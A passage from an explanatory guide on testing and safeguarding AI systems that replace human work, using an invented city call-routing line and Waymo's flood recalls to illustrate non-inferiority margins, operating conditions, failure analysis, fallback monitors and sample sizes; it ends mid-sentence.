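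The public seems to want more than equal safety. Liu, Yang and Xu's *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019) concluded from a survey in China that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones before people would tolerate them. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan's *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021) linked such demands partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Many of those people must be wrong, but a sober, careful driver who switches to a car that is only as safe as the average does take on more risk, so the demand is reasonable for that person. Survey respondents can also demand more safety without giving up a convenient ride. In practice, many people pay for robotaxis, although the pedestrians and cyclists around them have not made that choice.

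Waiting for a much better machine can also lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND Corporation report *The Enemy of Good*, modelled US road deaths under different policies for introducing self-driving cars. Allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver generally saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In some scenarios, it saved hundreds of thousands more lives over several decades.

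That conclusion depends on how starting early affects later improvement. Suppose the city can buy an AI now that misroutes 1.8% of calls, and expects to be able to buy one that misroutes 1% in a year. If it is free to switch when the better system arrives, buying now prevents 1,200 misroutings in the first year and adds none later. If buying now means a five-year contract, the city will have 54,000 misroutings over the five years, compared with 36,000 if it keeps its staff for a year and then buys the better system. The case for starting early also assumes that somebody can tell a system that is 10% safer from one that is 10% more dangerous, which takes a great deal of operating data.

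The incumbent's average performance is a defensible minimum while nothing better is available. Once something better is available, the buyer should also compare new systems with it.

### When a better average leaves one group worse off

Neither GAMAB nor the British test of overall road safety protects any particular group of people. Suppose the AI misroutes 10% of callers with limited English, compared with the staff's 6%, but only 1.2% of everyone else, compared with 1.8%. If few callers have limited English, the AI could misroute fewer calls overall while doing worse for that group. The city could let callers choose a language at the start and send those with limited English to a person.

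| Misrouted calls a year | Staff take all calls | AI takes all calls | Staff keep callers with limited English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers with limited English (30,000 calls) | 1,800 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Everyone else (570,000 calls) | 10,260 | 6,840 | 6,840 |
| Total | 12,060 | 9,840 | 8,640 |

Giving every call to the AI reduces total misroutings by 18% but adds 1,200 for callers with limited English. Some would accept that for the lower total. The city doesn't have to choose, because splitting the calls reduces the total further and harms neither group. If the city had set only an overall target, no one would have had a reason to look for that option.

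Separate limits require a separate sample for each group. A city that checked 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level could also expect about one to look worse by chance alone. Before the test, it should therefore name a few groups that it has reason to worry about.

### Choosing the margin

An AI exactly as good as the staff would still score slightly worse in about half of all tests, through the luck of the sample. A requirement to match the staff therefore needs a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest shortfall against the comparator that the buyer will still accept, fixed before the test. The AI passes if:

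upper confidence limit of (AI error rate − staff error rate) < margin

The upper confidence limit is the largest difference reasonably compatible with the results. If the margin is set to zero, the system must perform better than the staff instead of matching them.

Drug regulators usually require a new drug to keep a substantial part, often half, of the existing treatment's benefit over a placebo. The city could apply the same method by estimating how often callers would pick the wrong office without the line. If they would do so 10% of the time and staff misroute 2% of calls, the staff reduce errors by 8 percentage points. An AI that kept half of that reduction would misroute 6% of calls and still pass. That is three times the staff's rate, so this method gives only an outer limit.

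Weighing harms against benefits can be just as generous. Suppose the AI answers each call 30 seconds sooner, which saves callers 5,000 hours a year, and each misrouting wastes ten minutes. The time saved would offset 30,000 extra misroutings a year, allowing a misrouting rate 5 percentage points higher. But the people who reach the wrong office, some of them with an urgent problem, would bear all the harm so that every caller could save half a minute.

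The city could use the staff's own record to set a tighter margin. If their monthly misrouting rate usually varies between 1.8% and 2.2%, the city already tolerates swings of 0.2 points around the average. A margin of 0.2 points allows at most 1,200 more misrouted calls a year, a tenth more than now, and the city can ask residents whether shorter waits are worth that increase. A smaller margin would protect callers better, but halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of calls needed for the test.

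The margin should always be measured from the staff's original rate of 2%. If each new system only had to come within 0.2 points of the one before, five replacements in a row could raise the rate to 3% even though each met its target. Medical devices cleared by comparison with earlier devices can drift in the same way.

### A tolerance larger than the baseline

A pilot in government purchasing shows how a margin can go wrong. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who independently score bids for a contract. There were no correct scores to check against, so they used 200 synthetic tenders to measure how often the two reviewers' decisions were inconsistent. The rate was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for a person paired with the AI.

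Lee and colleagues also set a tolerance of 5%. In their general method, the tolerance limits the difference between the new process and the old one. Here, the difference in inconsistency rates is 2.8% − 3.0%, or −0.2 percentage points. In the test, however, they compared the 5% with the new process's whole inconsistency rate, 2.8%. The two comparisons would allow the new process to be worse than the old one by different amounts.

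| What the 5% limits | Highest inconsistency allowed | Compared with two people (3.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| The new process's rate | 5.0% | Two-thirds higher |
| The increase over the old process | 8.0% | 2.7 times as high |

On the second reading, which follows the paper's own formula, the tolerance is larger than the entire baseline, so inconsistency could more than double and the AI would still count as "no worse". On the phone line, a 5-point tolerance would allow the AI to misroute 42,000 calls a year instead of 12,000. To hold the tender reviewers to at most a tenth above the human rate, the tolerance would have had to be 0.3 points.

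The observed result was far from both limits, but 200 tenders is a small sample. If each tender counts once, 2.8% is between five and six tenders, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval extends to about 6%. Lee and colleagues report 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, possibly because they counted several scores per tender, but scores from the same tender are not fully independent.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliability, because an AI that shared the human reviewer's prejudices would agree with that reviewer more often. Governments use two reviewers partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes, and less disagreement may mean that they catch fewer. Lee and colleagues reduced this risk by not training the model on past decisions. They could have tested for it by planting known faults, such as a bid that misses a compulsory condition, and counting how many each pair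 caught. The AI appears to have agreed with a person about as often as another person would, but this is weak evidence that government can safely adopt the system.

### Written requirements for the phone line

The invented city lets the AI make slightly more ordinary errors than its staff do, in return for shorter waits. For dangerous errors, it sets a fixed limit at half the staff's rate, which it can expect to meet by having a person check the flagged calls. It also limits how many calls the AI may pass to staff.

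| Measure | Threshold | Conditions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted calls | At most 0.2 percentage points above the staff's measured 2%, at the upper 95% confidence limit | Every kind of call the AI will take, at all hours | Blind review of random samples of AI and staff transfers |
| Dangerously misrouted calls | At most 1 in 20,000 (30 a year), then lower as far as reasonably practicable | All calls, including during storms and on bad lines | Transcript searches, planted test calls, and gas company and ambulance records |
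| Misrouted callers with limited English | No more than the staff's measured 6% | Calls in every language the line offers | A separate sample, reviewed in the same way |
| Calls passed to a person | At most 10%, including flagged calls | Normal traffic, reported separately for emergencies | Complete call logs |
| Time open | At least 99.9% a year | 24 hours a day, including maintenance | Automatic test calls from outside the city's network |

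## Stating the operating conditions and designing for departures from them

The invented city's limit of 30 dangerous misroutings a year covers every call, including calls during storms and on bad lines. The city can leave some of those calls to its staff instead of the AI, provided the phone system can recognise them as they come in.

### Conditions that software can check

"Normal traffic with reasonable sound quality" is no use as an operating condition. Two engineers could disagree about whether a call meets it, and software couldn't apply it at all. A usable condition has something to measure, a limit and an action for calls beyond the limit. The city might write these:

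| Condition | The AI may take the call if | How the system checks | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The question concerns an address in the city | Street name or postcode | A person takes the call |
| Weather | No severe weather warning covers the city | Weather service's data feed, every five minutes | Staff take calls about gas, power, water and roads |
| Users | The caller speaks a language the city has tested | Caller's choice at the start | A person takes the call |
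| Input | The speech-recognition score is above a set level | Score for each sentence | The AI asks once more, then passes the call on |
| Load | At most 15 callers are on the line | Phone system's own count | New calls go to staff |
| Connected tools | The directory of offices answers a test query | Automatic query every minute | A keypad menu takes over |

The load limit should come from the city's own tests. An average of 68 calls an hour, at three minutes each, means three or four callers are on the line at once. A storm that brought five times the usual traffic would put about 17 on the line, which is over the limit.

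The measurements can fail too. If the weather feed goes down, the software should treat the missing reading as bad weather. Sound quality is harder to check, because the score comes from the speech-recognition model, which can give a high score to a word it has transcribed incorrectly.

Exclusions cost money because somebody has to take the excluded calls. If weather warnings cover 30 days a year, the city needs enough staff to take calls on those days, which are also its busiest.

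The city will also face conditions that nobody foresaw, and these often look like allowed ones because the city measures only what it thought to measure. Suppose the tax authority posts a letter about a new rebate to every household and prints the city's number on it by mistake. The callers live in the city, speak clearly and ring on a dry day, so they pass every check in the table. The AI then sends them all to the city's tax office, whose staff know nothing about the rebate.

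A list of permitted subjects gives better protection than a list of forbidden ones, because a forbidden list allows everything its writers forgot. If the AI may handle only the 60 subjects the city has tested, and rebates are not among them, calls about rebates should go to a person. That still depends on the software recognising that rebates are not on the list.

### Looking for failures before building

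Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding weak points while they are still cheap to fix. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949. Engineers list how each part of the design could fail, what would cause the failure, what warning there would be and what could prevent or limit the harm. They score each failure, deal with the worst ones and then score them again.

Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by looking for failures at four levels. On the phone line, a component failure would be the model picking the wrong office, and an operating-loop failure would be the model asking a caller the same question over and over. A conduct failure would be promising a refund it has no authority to give, and a network failure would be passing callers back and forth with another office's AI.

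Three rows of the city's analysis might look like this. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst.

| Failure | Cause | Warning sign | Control | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller with a gas leak reaches housing repairs | Caller mentions a smell but not gas | Housing staff pass the call on | Emergency key on the keypad; a person checks urgent calls | 10 | 3 | 6 | 180 |
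| Callers reach an office's old number | Office moved and nobody updated the directory | Transfers ring unanswered | Nightly test call to every number | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Callers with limited English reach the wrong office | Too few such calls in the training data | Same number rings again within ten minutes | Language choice at the start; staff take these calls | 4 | 8 | 7 | 224 |

Multiplying the scores ranks misrouted callers with limited English above the gas leak, even though the leak could kill someone. The scores are only rankings, so a severity of 10 is not two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. In 2019, the US and German car industries' joint handbook replaced multiplication with a table that considers severity first. The city should do the same and start with the gas leak.

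Adding the emergency key and the human check might cut the gas-leak row to 10 × 2 × 3 = 60. The severity score stays at 10, because the controls make the mistake rarer and easier to catch but no less dangerous when it happens.

Examining a system part by part can miss harm that arises even when each part works. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, a technician follows it, and no single component seems to have failed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, trace many such failures to engineers who draw the system's boundary too narrowly and leave out the people and organisations around it. They cite researchers who applied a broader method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, to a prescription-monitoring system and to face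 recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

### When nothing has malfunctioned

Carmakers deal with malfunctions, such as a dead sensor or a software bug, under the ISO 26262 standard. Its companion, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that cause harm although every part works as designed.

Such harm can arise because the specification leaves out a situation, or because a component performs too poorly in one, as a camera might when it faces a low sun. Either shortcoming can have no effect until a triggering condition occurs. On the phone line, that condition could be a call from someone who smells rotten eggs. The software has no bug and the directory is correct, but nobody specified that this smell can mean gas. The standard also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee. For example, callers may say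 "emergency" once they learn that it gets them a person faster.

Under ISO 21448, engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They reduce the known hazards by changing the design or excluding the situation. They search for unknown hazards with varied and realistic tests, and add each one they find to the known list. Some unknown hazards will always remain, so the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

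The standard is written for road vehicles and doesn't bind a city phone line. Its main addition to an FMEA is a question for each row about how the part could cause harm while doing exactly what the specification requires.

### Recognising unfamiliar input and referring it

A low confidence score from the model can serve as a simple warning that an input is unfamiliar, but this check can miss unfamiliar inputs because models can also be confident about nonsense. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) generated images that people saw as static or abstract patterns, but image classifiers labelled them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence.

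A second model can estimate how typical each input is of the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained such models on photographs of animals and vehicles, but the models rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than those of animals and vehicles. Methods for detecting unfamiliar input have improved since, but researchers mostly test them on kinds of input chosen in advance, so good results may not carry over to other kinds.

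False alarms are the main drawback of a detector for unfamiliar calls. Suppose 600 of the phone line's 600,000 calls a year are truly unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 540 unfamiliar calls and 29,970 ordinary ones, so about one flag in 56 is right. Those flags would use up about half of the 60,000 calls a year that the city lets the AI pass to staff.

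The next step is to decide which doubtful calls to refer. Ignoring the person's own errors, the AI should refer a call if:

chance of misrouting × cost of a misrouting > cost of a referral

If misrouting a call wastes ten minutes and referring it takes one minute, the AI should refer any call with more than a 10% chance of being misrouted. For a possible gas leak, where an error could do far more harm, a 1 in 1,000 chance may be enough to justify a referral.

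The benefit depends on whether the AI gives low confidence scores to the calls it would misroute. Suppose the AI alone would misroute 3% of calls, or 18,000 a year, and it refers the 60,000 calls with the lowest scores.

| What the referred calls are like | AI's errors on calls it keeps | Staff's errors on referred calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They include 10,000 of the AI's errors; staff misroute 4% because the calls are hard | 8,000 | 2,400 | 10,400 (1.7%) |
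| They are no harder than the rest; staff misroute 2% | 16,200 | 1,200 | 17,400 (2.9%) |

The AI and staff together beat the staff's old rate of 2% when the scores are useful, but when the scores are useless, the city pays for 60,000 referrals that bring almost no benefit.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic signal without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes refer the decision to a person through what the company calls a "confirmation check", according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Referral works well while requests arrive one at a time. On the phone line, seven referrals an hour would take one person about 20 minutes. In a storm with five times as many calls, an AI that referred 40% of them would send staff 137 an hour, enough to keep seven people busy without a break. Unusual conditions tend to produce many referrals at once,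 so the city has to staff for the storm or accept that callers will wait.

People who take referrals may also accept whatever the AI suggests. The city can reduce this risk by showing the AI's suggested office only after they have heard the caller.

### A monitor and a simple backup

Another approach is to back up a complex controller with a simpler one that engineers understand well. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this arrangement, the *simplex architecture*, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complex controller normally runs the machine, but a monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller couldn't recover. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose newer flight-control software had a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

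A buyer who is replacing an older system may therefore already own a suitable backup. The city's backup could be a keypad menu ("press 1 for housing"), which may misroute more ordinary calls than the AI but behaves the same way every day. The monitor could count the callers who ring back within ten minutes. If every misrouted caller does so, a 2% error rate produces about four callbacks in each block of 200 calls. Switching to the menu when a block reaches 12 callbacks would cause two or three false alarms a year. If the AI suddenly began to misroute 10% of calls, the monitor would trip after about 120 calls. That would take a little under two hours, which is acceptable for calls about parking permits but far too long for calls about gas leaks.

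Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards and backups of this kind because they think it is infeasible at present to prove that an AI component is free of serious faults. If the guard and backup are sound, the whole system can be safe without much trust in the AI. The main difficulty is perception. A guard that prevents a car from hitting other vehicles must locate those vehicles, which usually requires AI.

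The phone line has the same problem. The city's simple search for urgent words depends on a transcript from a speech-recognition model. If the model turns "gas" into "grass" on a crackling line, the search misses the call and the AI sends the caller to the parks department. The emergency key avoids this because a keypad tone needs no speech recognition, but it protects only callers who remember to press it. The city should therefore have both the key and the word search.

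Using a second AI as the guard may add little protection. If a checker caught 95% of wrong transfers independently of the first system, it would cut 12,000 errors to 600. But if the two systems shared the same misunderstanding in half of the 12,000 cases, 6,300 errors would remain. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

### Limits on action, and stopping

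Limits on an AI's authority reduce the harm it can do even if nobody notices that it has gone wrong. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like that of "an untrusted service account". Software outside the agent should enforce the limits so that the agent cannot waive them. On the phone line, this software might let the AI transfer calls only to numbers in the directory, and prevent it from editing the directory or ending a call that mentions an emergency. Instructions in the prompt are a weaker safeguard because the model may not follow them.

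The city could also cap transfers to any one office at 30 an hour, which would have limited the damage from the rebate letter. The cap would also block genuine calls to the roads department after a storm, so a person needs to be able to lift it. Permissions also don't prevent the line's most common error, sending a call to the wrong office, because the AI is allowed to make those transfers.

When a system can't continue, it needs a *fallback*: a simpler system, a person who takes over, or a safe stop. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that comes to a halt. Trains can usually stop safely because signals keep other trains away. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a fast lane may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent.

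Stopping also becomes more dangerous when many machines do it at once. Many of Waymo's cars stopped at intersections during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or fire. On the gas company's phone line, the worst way to stop would be to hang up on callers. If the AI fails, the phone system should switch them to the keypad menu, which should open with a recorded message giving the company's emergency number.

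### Waymo's flood recall

Waymo's recall of April and May 2026 tested one of these measures, narrowing the operating conditions, in real weather. On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on, according to the company's filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood swept it into a creek, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reported that high water had caught another Waymo in the city about two weeks earlier.

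Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its vehicles that could drive without a person. It described the defect as a tendency on higher-speed roads to "slow but not stop" for a flooded lane. The car had already detected the water, so a better detector of unfamiliar conditions would not have helped. Waymo left the cause field on the recall form blank. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* attributes the defect to the lack of a rule to make the car stop. If that is right, the car did what its designers had specified, and the hazard is the kind that ISO 21448 covers.

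On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from higher-speed roads at risk of flooding. The company could apply these restrictions to the whole fleet within hours, but they did not change how a car responded when it reached water. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it was also working on "additional software safeguards". The final remedy was still in development on 11 May, when the regulator told Waymo to file an amended report describing it (NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026)).

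Nine days later, another empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. The water came almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The Next Web reported that the street flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and that Waymo's monitoring relied partly on those alerts. The operating conditions excluded likely floods, but the check for them had no signal to act on. If this was a low-speed street, the restriction may not have covered it even with a warning. The Washington Times (2026) reported a passenger's account that her Waymo hit a pool of water in Atlanta without slowing as much as she had expected.

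Waymo then paused its service in Atlanta and three Texas cities besides San Antonio, where it had offered no rides since April. A complete pause is the most reliable way to keep cars out of floods, but people who depend on the service lose it.

Floods were still stopping Waymo's cars in November 2026. On the 18th, the company paused its San Francisco Bay Area service after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded*, 2026). Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Stopping at the water's edge is better than driving in, but a stopped car can block an ambulance. Five days later, Waymo paused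 its San Francisco service again ahead of expected rain and unusually high tides (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides*, 2026).

A second recall followed a similar course. In spring 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed. It began returning to freeways on 25 June with software that recognised the zones better and slowed the cars near them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after cars had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). By then, California had banned Waymo from its freeways (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). The June software had apparently not justified widening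 the operating conditions to include freeways again.

Human drivers make the same mistake in floods. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says that over half of flood drownings happen when someone drives into dangerous water. Nobody has published flood incidents per mile for both Waymo and human drivers, so we can't conclude from these cases that Waymo's cars are worse. But the cases do show that a restriction works only if the signal that triggers it is reliable. The invented city should therefore not rely on the weather feed alone. It could also hand calls to staff whenever traffic doubles within ten minutes or several callers in a row mention water.

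### What nobody foresaw

The Next Web draws the broader conclusion from the floods that a company can't write rules for every situation its cars will meet. This is true, and it applies to every measure above. The article contrasts Waymo with Wayve, a British company whose cars learn from driving data instead of relying on detailed maps and hand-written rules. But training data can also miss situations, and these gaps may be harder to find because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, engineers can't inspect a learned system's behaviour the way they can read a rule.

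It is possible to estimate how much a test has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next call shows a new kind of problem ≈ kinds of problem seen exactly once ÷ calls reviewed

If reviewers of 10,000 pilot calls find five kinds of problem that each occurred once, the chance that a later call has a kind of problem not seen in the pilot is about 1 in 2,000. Over a year of 600,000 calls, that would mean roughly 300 such calls. The estimate holds only if later calls resemble the pilot's, so an estimate from a pilot run during a dry summer would not apply during floods.

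Some measures work even when nobody foresaw the cause of a problem. The monitor that counts repeat callers would detect the misrouting caused by the rebate letter within hours, although nobody had planned for rebates, because it detects misrouted callers whatever the reason. The emergency key works for any emergency the caller recognises. If two controls cost about the same, the city should prefer the one tied to the harm over the one tied to a particular cause.

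Even these controls need a clear definition of harm. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a system can tolerate faults only if its requirements are precise enough to show when it has entered an error state. "A caller who smells gas must reach the gas company" is precise enough. But no simple check can identify the right office for every question about a garden wall, and if one could, the city could use it instead of buying the AI.

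The city has to learn from those ordinary errors as they happen. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this approach for new technology where some failures are tolerable, but not where the harm is irreversible. If the system mishandles a question about a wall, the caller loses ten minutes and the city corrects the fault. The city should keep a person on every gas leak call it can identify until it has evidence from storms and bad phone lines as well as ordinary days.

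## Gathering enough evidence: sample sizes, trials and parallel running

The invented city has written its requirements and now has to find out whether an AI meets them. The limit on dangerous misroutings is the hardest to check because these errors are so rare.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the AI handles n calls without a single dangerous misrouting. If its true rate is p and the calls are independent of one another, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the clean run is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

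(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, the city needs 30,000 calls without a dangerous misrouting to show with 95% confidence that the AI's rate is below the staff's 1 in 10,000. The city's own limit is stricter, at 1 in 20,000, so it needs 60,000 such calls, or about five weeks of traffic.

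A test that allows no failures will often reject a good system. An AI that dangerously misroutes calls at half the permitted rate would get through 60,000 calls without such an error only 22% of the time. The city can allow a few failures if it checks more calls.

| Dangerous misroutings allowed | Calls needed to show a rate below 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a fifth of the limit |
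|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 126,000 | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | 210,000 | 57% | 98% |

The city has to choose a row before the test starts. If it began with 60,000 calls and moved down a row each time the AI failed, a system right at the limit would get several chances to pass, and the risk of accepting it would rise above 5%.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers catch only 90% of dangerous misroutings, a clean run has to cover about 67,000 calls instead of 60,000. The assumption of independence is harder to check. One fault could affect every caller who mentions rotten eggs, and it would go undetected in five weeks without such a caller.

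A smaller test would use only urgent calls, which account for nearly all dangerous misroutings. The city gets about 6,000 urgent calls a year, so the limit of 30 dangerous misroutings a year is one in 200, and 600 urgent calls without a failure would be enough. The city could have people place 600 test calls in a week. But someone scripting a call about a gas leak will tend to include the word "gas", which a real caller might not. Replaying real urgent calls from the archive is better if the city has enough of them.

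### Deaths on the road

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that a fleet was 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same hundred cars. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

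Waymo's commercial service had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, close to the 275 million, but those miles included fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died. The Waymo did nothing to cause the crash, but the death still has to count because the human figure also includes deaths in crashes that a driver was merely caught up in. With that death alone, the upper limit on Waymo's rate is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the national figure of 1.09. That figure also covers country roads and freeways, so a fair test would use deaths on the streets where Waymo drives.

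Waymo may need far fewer than 11 billion miles, because a large difference takes much less data to show than a small one. If its cars reduce deaths by 80%, about as much as they reduce injury crashes, they would have an 87% chance of driving 580 million miles with no more than two deaths. That record would be enough to show a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

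### The interval around 64 crashes

For more common events, the mileage is already large enough. The insurance institute's researchers counted 64 police-reportable crashes in 50 million driverless miles. When events are rare and independent, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, here 8. A 95% interval extends about two standard deviations each way, from 48 to 80 crashes. The exact calculation gives 49.3 to 81.7, or 0.99 to 1.63 crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was between 60% and 76% lower, a difference that luck can't explain.

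The two crashes in Austin give an interval of 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the cars could be far safer or far more dangerous than Austin's drivers.

These intervals account only for chance. Another 50 million miles would narrow them, but it would still be unclear which crashes a person would have reported, and that affects the rate far more than chance does.

### Testing that the AI is not meaningfully worse

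The city's limit on ordinary misroutings is set relative to its staff's error rate, so it has to measure both the staff and the AI. It needs a non-inferiority test, in which the AI passes if the upper confidence limit on the difference between its error rate and the staff's is below the allowed margin. The sample size depends on the error rates, the margin and the risks the city chooses to accept of passing an AI that makes too many errors or failing one that is good enough.

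Take a margin of half a percentage point, which is easier to test than the 0.2 points the city settled on. The city wants an AI that is exactly half a point worse than the staff to have at most a 2.5% chance of passing, which puts 1.96 into the formula. It also wants an AI exactly as good as the staff to have a 90% chance of passing (the test's *power*), which puts in 1.28. With both sides misrouting 2%:

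calls in each group = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 16,500

Suppose the staff misroute 330 of 16,500 calls and the AI misroutes 350 of the same number. The AI's rate is 0.12 percentage points higher, with an upper limit of 0.43 points on the difference, so it passes. If the AI misroutes 380 instead, the difference is 0.30 points and the upper limit is 0.62, so it fails. Yet an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference between the AI and the staff in either case.

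Buyers and vendors often take "no significant difference" to mean "equally good", and the smaller the test, the easier it is to get that result. If an AI and the staff each handled 500 calls, and the AI misrouted 15 while the staff misrouted 10, the difference would not be statistically significant, even though the AI's observed error rate was 50% higher.

Tight margins are expensive if the AI is only as good as the staff, and much cheaper if it is better.

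| Margin | Calls in each group if the AI truly misroutes 2% | If it truly misroutes 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 16,500 | 3,600 |
| 0.2 percentage points | 103,000 | 7,400 |

A vendor confident that its system will outperform the staff should therefore have little objection to a strict margin. But a city that expects the system only to match the staff would have to review about 206,000 calls, unless it uses a more efficient method of comparison.

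### Failures too rare to test for

Testing can't show that a system meets the strictest reliability targets, whatever the budget. Demonstrating aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without one, equivalent to 10,000 aircraft flying non-stop for 34 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument about software and rejects two ways round it. Engineers can't safely extrapolate from the rate at which they find and fix bugs, because they would be going far beyond the data. Nor can they multiply the failure rates of several separately written versions, because showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as showing the low rate itself.

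Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider an assessor who starts with no firm view about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for a year without failing. The assessor should give it only about a 50% chance of running for another year without failing. On the phone line, 60,000 calls without a failure would give about an even chance that the next 60,000 were also free of failures. An assessor can be confident of a one-in-a-billion failure rate after any feasible test only if they were nearly confident of it beforehand.

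Some of this confidence can come from earlier use. If a neighbouring city has run the same AI for 40,000 calls without a dangerous misrouting, and each of those calls counts as half a local one, together they count as 20,000 and the city needs only 40,000 of its own. The weight of one half is a judgement about how similar the two cities are. A vendor will want a higher weight, so the city should set it before seeing the results.

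Adding a check on the AI's decisions can reduce the number of calls needed as evidence. If a person or a separate checker catches 90% of the AI's dangerous misroutings, the AI's own rate only has to stay below 1 in 2,000 for the whole service to stay below 1 in 20,000. Showing that would take 6,000 calls without a dangerous misrouting by the AI, instead of 60,000. The city would still have to show that the checker catches 90% of the AI's actual errors, since the checker and the AI may fail on the same calls.

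Bloomfield and Rushby think that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks. For greater risks, engineers of critical systems have relied on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for an AI trained on examples. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a rare failure is one in a million demands. To show that its failures are that rare, the phone line would have to handle three million calls without one. That would take five years, and no vendor will leave a model unchanged for that long.

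### Four ways to run the comparison

| Method | What happens | Callers exposed to the AI's errors | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | The AI routes recorded calls | None | How callers would have answered the AI's own questions |
| Silent parallel running | Clerks route live calls while the AI logs what it would have done | None | How callers behave with a machine |
| Staged handover | The AI takes 1% of calls, then 5%, then 25% | Few at first | Whether a change came from the AI or from the season |
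| Randomised trial | The phone system assigns callers to the AI or the staff by chance | Everyone assigned to the AI | Slow effects, such as clerks losing practice |

Testing on past records is the easiest way to start. The city can run a year of calls through the AI in a few days, including those from every storm. It should withhold the most recent months from the vendor, who might otherwise train the AI on the calls used to test it.

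Silent parallel running solves most of the problem of the 206,000 calls, because the AI and the clerks route the *same* calls. Suppose both misroute 2% and half of each side's errors fall on the same calls. Then exactly one of them is right on 2% of calls, and only those calls can separate them:

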